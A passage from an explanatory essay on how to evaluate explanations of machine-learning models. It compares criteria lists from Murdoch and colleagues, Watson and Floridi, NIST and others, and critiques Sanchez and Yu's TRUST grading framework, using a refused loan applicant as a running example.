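Her tests compare an explanation with a model, so they test descriptive accuracy. The argument from idealisation is a good reason to accept less than perfect descriptive accuracy for some purposes, but we still need to measure it. We can't tell a successful idealisation from a misleading one without measuring where the explanation departs from the model and whether the departure matters. Sullivan also distinguishes how a model idealises the world from how an explanation idealises a model, which is close to the distinction between predictive and descriptive accuracy.

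The same idealisation can also work for one audience and fail for another. Physicists know when the ideal gas law breaks down, but Dana may not realise that the lender's seven rules are a simplification. Sullivan therefore wants user studies to check whether people recognise an explanation's limits. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, consider simplified models useful for teaching trained professionals to predict what a system will do and how it might fail. They compare such a model to a do-it-yourself kit, which a practitioner can use to answer her own "what if" questions. A loan applicant would probably prefer to be given the answers instead of a model for working them out.

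Philosophers disagree about whether a false account can provide understanding. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) describes views ranging from the position that only true explanations provide understanding, through views that allow some of the information to be false, to the position that distorted or false accounts can provide it too. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that, under certain conditions, people can gain objectual understanding of an opaque model, which is roughly a grasp of the model as a whole. It does not extend this claim to explanatory understanding, or knowing why the model behaves as it does. If this is right, a surrogate might be good enough for a manager who wants a general picture of the lender's network but not for Dana, who wants to know why it refused her.

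### Other lists of criteria

Other researchers divide the subject differently. The philosophers David Watson and Luciano Floridi judge explanations by accuracy, simplicity and relevance. NIST, the US standards agency, has four principles: a system should provide explanations, the explanations should be meaningful to their audience, they should accurately reflect how the system reached its output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. *Position* ends with a checklist for research papers that covers definitions, falsifiable claims, faithfulness, practical applications and evaluation in the intended setting.

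| | Model and world | Explanation and model | Explanation and audience | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murdoch and colleagues | Predictive accuracy | Descriptive accuracy | Relevance | |
| Watson and Floridi | | Accuracy | Relevance | Simplicity |
| NIST | Knowledge limits (in part) | Explanation accuracy | Meaningful | Providing an explanation |
| *Position* | | Faithfulness | Application, evaluation in context | Clear definition, falsifiable claims |

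All four lists separate an explanation's accuracy from its value to an audience, but only Murdoch and colleagues make the model's predictive accuracy a separate criterion. NIST's principle about limits comes closest, but it concerns when a system should be used rather than how well it has learned the relationships in its data. Leaving out predictive accuracy matters little to Dana, who wants to know about a decision the network has already made, but it matters to a biologist who wants to learn about genes.

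Watson and Floridi treat simplicity as a criterion, while Murdoch and colleagues treat it as a way to meet their three criteria. A separate score for simplicity would be easy to calculate, but it could reward a lender for shortening an explanation that its officers already understood. If the shorter version helps them, a test of relevance should detect the improvement.

Zhong's framework divides the process of explanation, rather than its quality, into separate roles for interpreting the data, the model and the output, for optional post hoc analysis, and for combining the results. This can help an investigator find the step that introduced an error. But as Zhong acknowledges, describing a method in these terms doesn't show that its explanations are faithful or that anyone understands them.

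### The TRUST framework

Sanchez and Yu built on the three criteria in TRUST, a framework for grading interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence.

1. The model, the interpretation method and its output meet the three original criteria for a specific task. Predictive accuracy has to include results for important subgroups and the worst errors, as well as the average.
2. Independent experts can review the output efficiently, in a format they know, with safeguards against simply approving whatever looks plausible.
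3. The output stays stable under small changes, means the same thing to different readers, and has been checked on representative examples.
4. The method works on dozens of varied tasks, and on artificial problems with known answers.
5. The output suggests a new experiment or intervention, and the results confirm it.

The last two tiers address a weakness in the original criteria. A method could satisfy all three on a single dataset, as many published methods appear to, and fail on the next. The fifth tier also turns Murdoch and colleagues' preference for solving real problems into a more definite requirement that someone act on the interpretation and find out whether it was right.

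The first tier, however, blurs the distinction between descriptive accuracy and human relevance. Sanchez and Yu define descriptive accuracy as faithfulness to the system's internal decision-making, but they add that the output must be "understandable to the desired stakeholders". By this definition, translating Dana's explanation into her first language could raise its descriptive accuracy, even though the translation makes the same claims about the network. So a low score could mean either that the explanation is false or that she can't read it.

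The framework also gives one overall grade to the first tier, so a reader who sees only that grade can't tell which of the three criteria a method failed. Sanchez and Yu graded four methods.

| Tier | Iterative random forests | CD-T | SPEX | Generative causal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original three criteria | Robust | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 2. Expert review | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
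| 3. Stability and shared meaning | Robust | Partial | Unaddressed | Partial |
| 4. Range of tasks | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Confirmed by new experiments | Robust | Unaddressed | Unaddressed | Robust |

Researchers applied CD-T, which finds circuits in language models, to a model that reads pathology reports and scores the severity of prostate cancer. The model was accurate, and CD-T described it more faithfully than an earlier method. But a circuit shows how information moves through the model, and a urologist may not be able to connect that to a medical reason. Sanchez and Yu write that this one gap counts against CD-T in each of the first three tiers. A developer who saw three grades of "partial" might look for three problems, or try to make the circuits more faithful when the urologists mainly needed a better way to read them.

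SPEX identifies combinations of words that jointly affect a language model's answer. It was about 20% more faithful than methods that score each word separately, but researchers found the combinations hard to interpret. To check whether the combinations made sense, SPEX's developers compared them with words that people had marked as supporting the answer. This comparison was imperfect because people had marked single words rather than combinations.

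Generative causal testing has the opposite problem. It uses a language model to summarise the phrases that seem to activate a part of the brain, then generates a story designed to activate that part and measures people's responses in a scanner. Experts can read the summary easily, but the language model may have oversimplified or invented something. Sanchez and Yu count this against descriptive accuracy and count the clearer wording in the method's favour elsewhere. Their assessment therefore separates accuracy from clarity, although their definition blurs the two.

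The grades are also hard to compare because the framework doesn't specify numerical thresholds for "robust" and "partial". Iterative random forests and generative causal testing both got "robust" on the fifth tier, although experiments confirmed a smaller share of the predictions from generative causal testing. Part of the fifth-tier evidence for iterative random forests comes from the fruit-fly study, where earlier research had already reported 16 of the 20 pairs. Agreement with earlier research supports the method but doesn't meet the tier's requirement for a prospective test.

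The heart study is better evidence, because laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five suggested genes and gene combinations after the method identified them. With only five cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. Yu helped develop iterative random forests, the method with the highest grades, and co-wrote the papers behind the other three. Independent reviewers would need to grade these methods alongside ones from other research groups before the grades could show much about how the methods compare.

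The heart study might seem to make separate scores unnecessary. Its forest predicted heart muscle mass only slightly better than other models, in a setting where prediction is difficult. But once an experiment confirmed that a combination of genes affected the heart, a biologist could rely on that result without knowing how accurately the method described the forest.

The researchers would still need to work out what went wrong with the suggestion that the experiments didn't confirm. The forest may have learned a false pattern, the method may have misdescribed the forest, or the experiment may have missed a real effect. Training forests on data from other people would help test the first possibility, and examining how the original forest's predictions depend on those genes would help test the second. The lender couldn't use a laboratory experiment to find out why its network refused Dana,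 because only tests on the network can answer that question.
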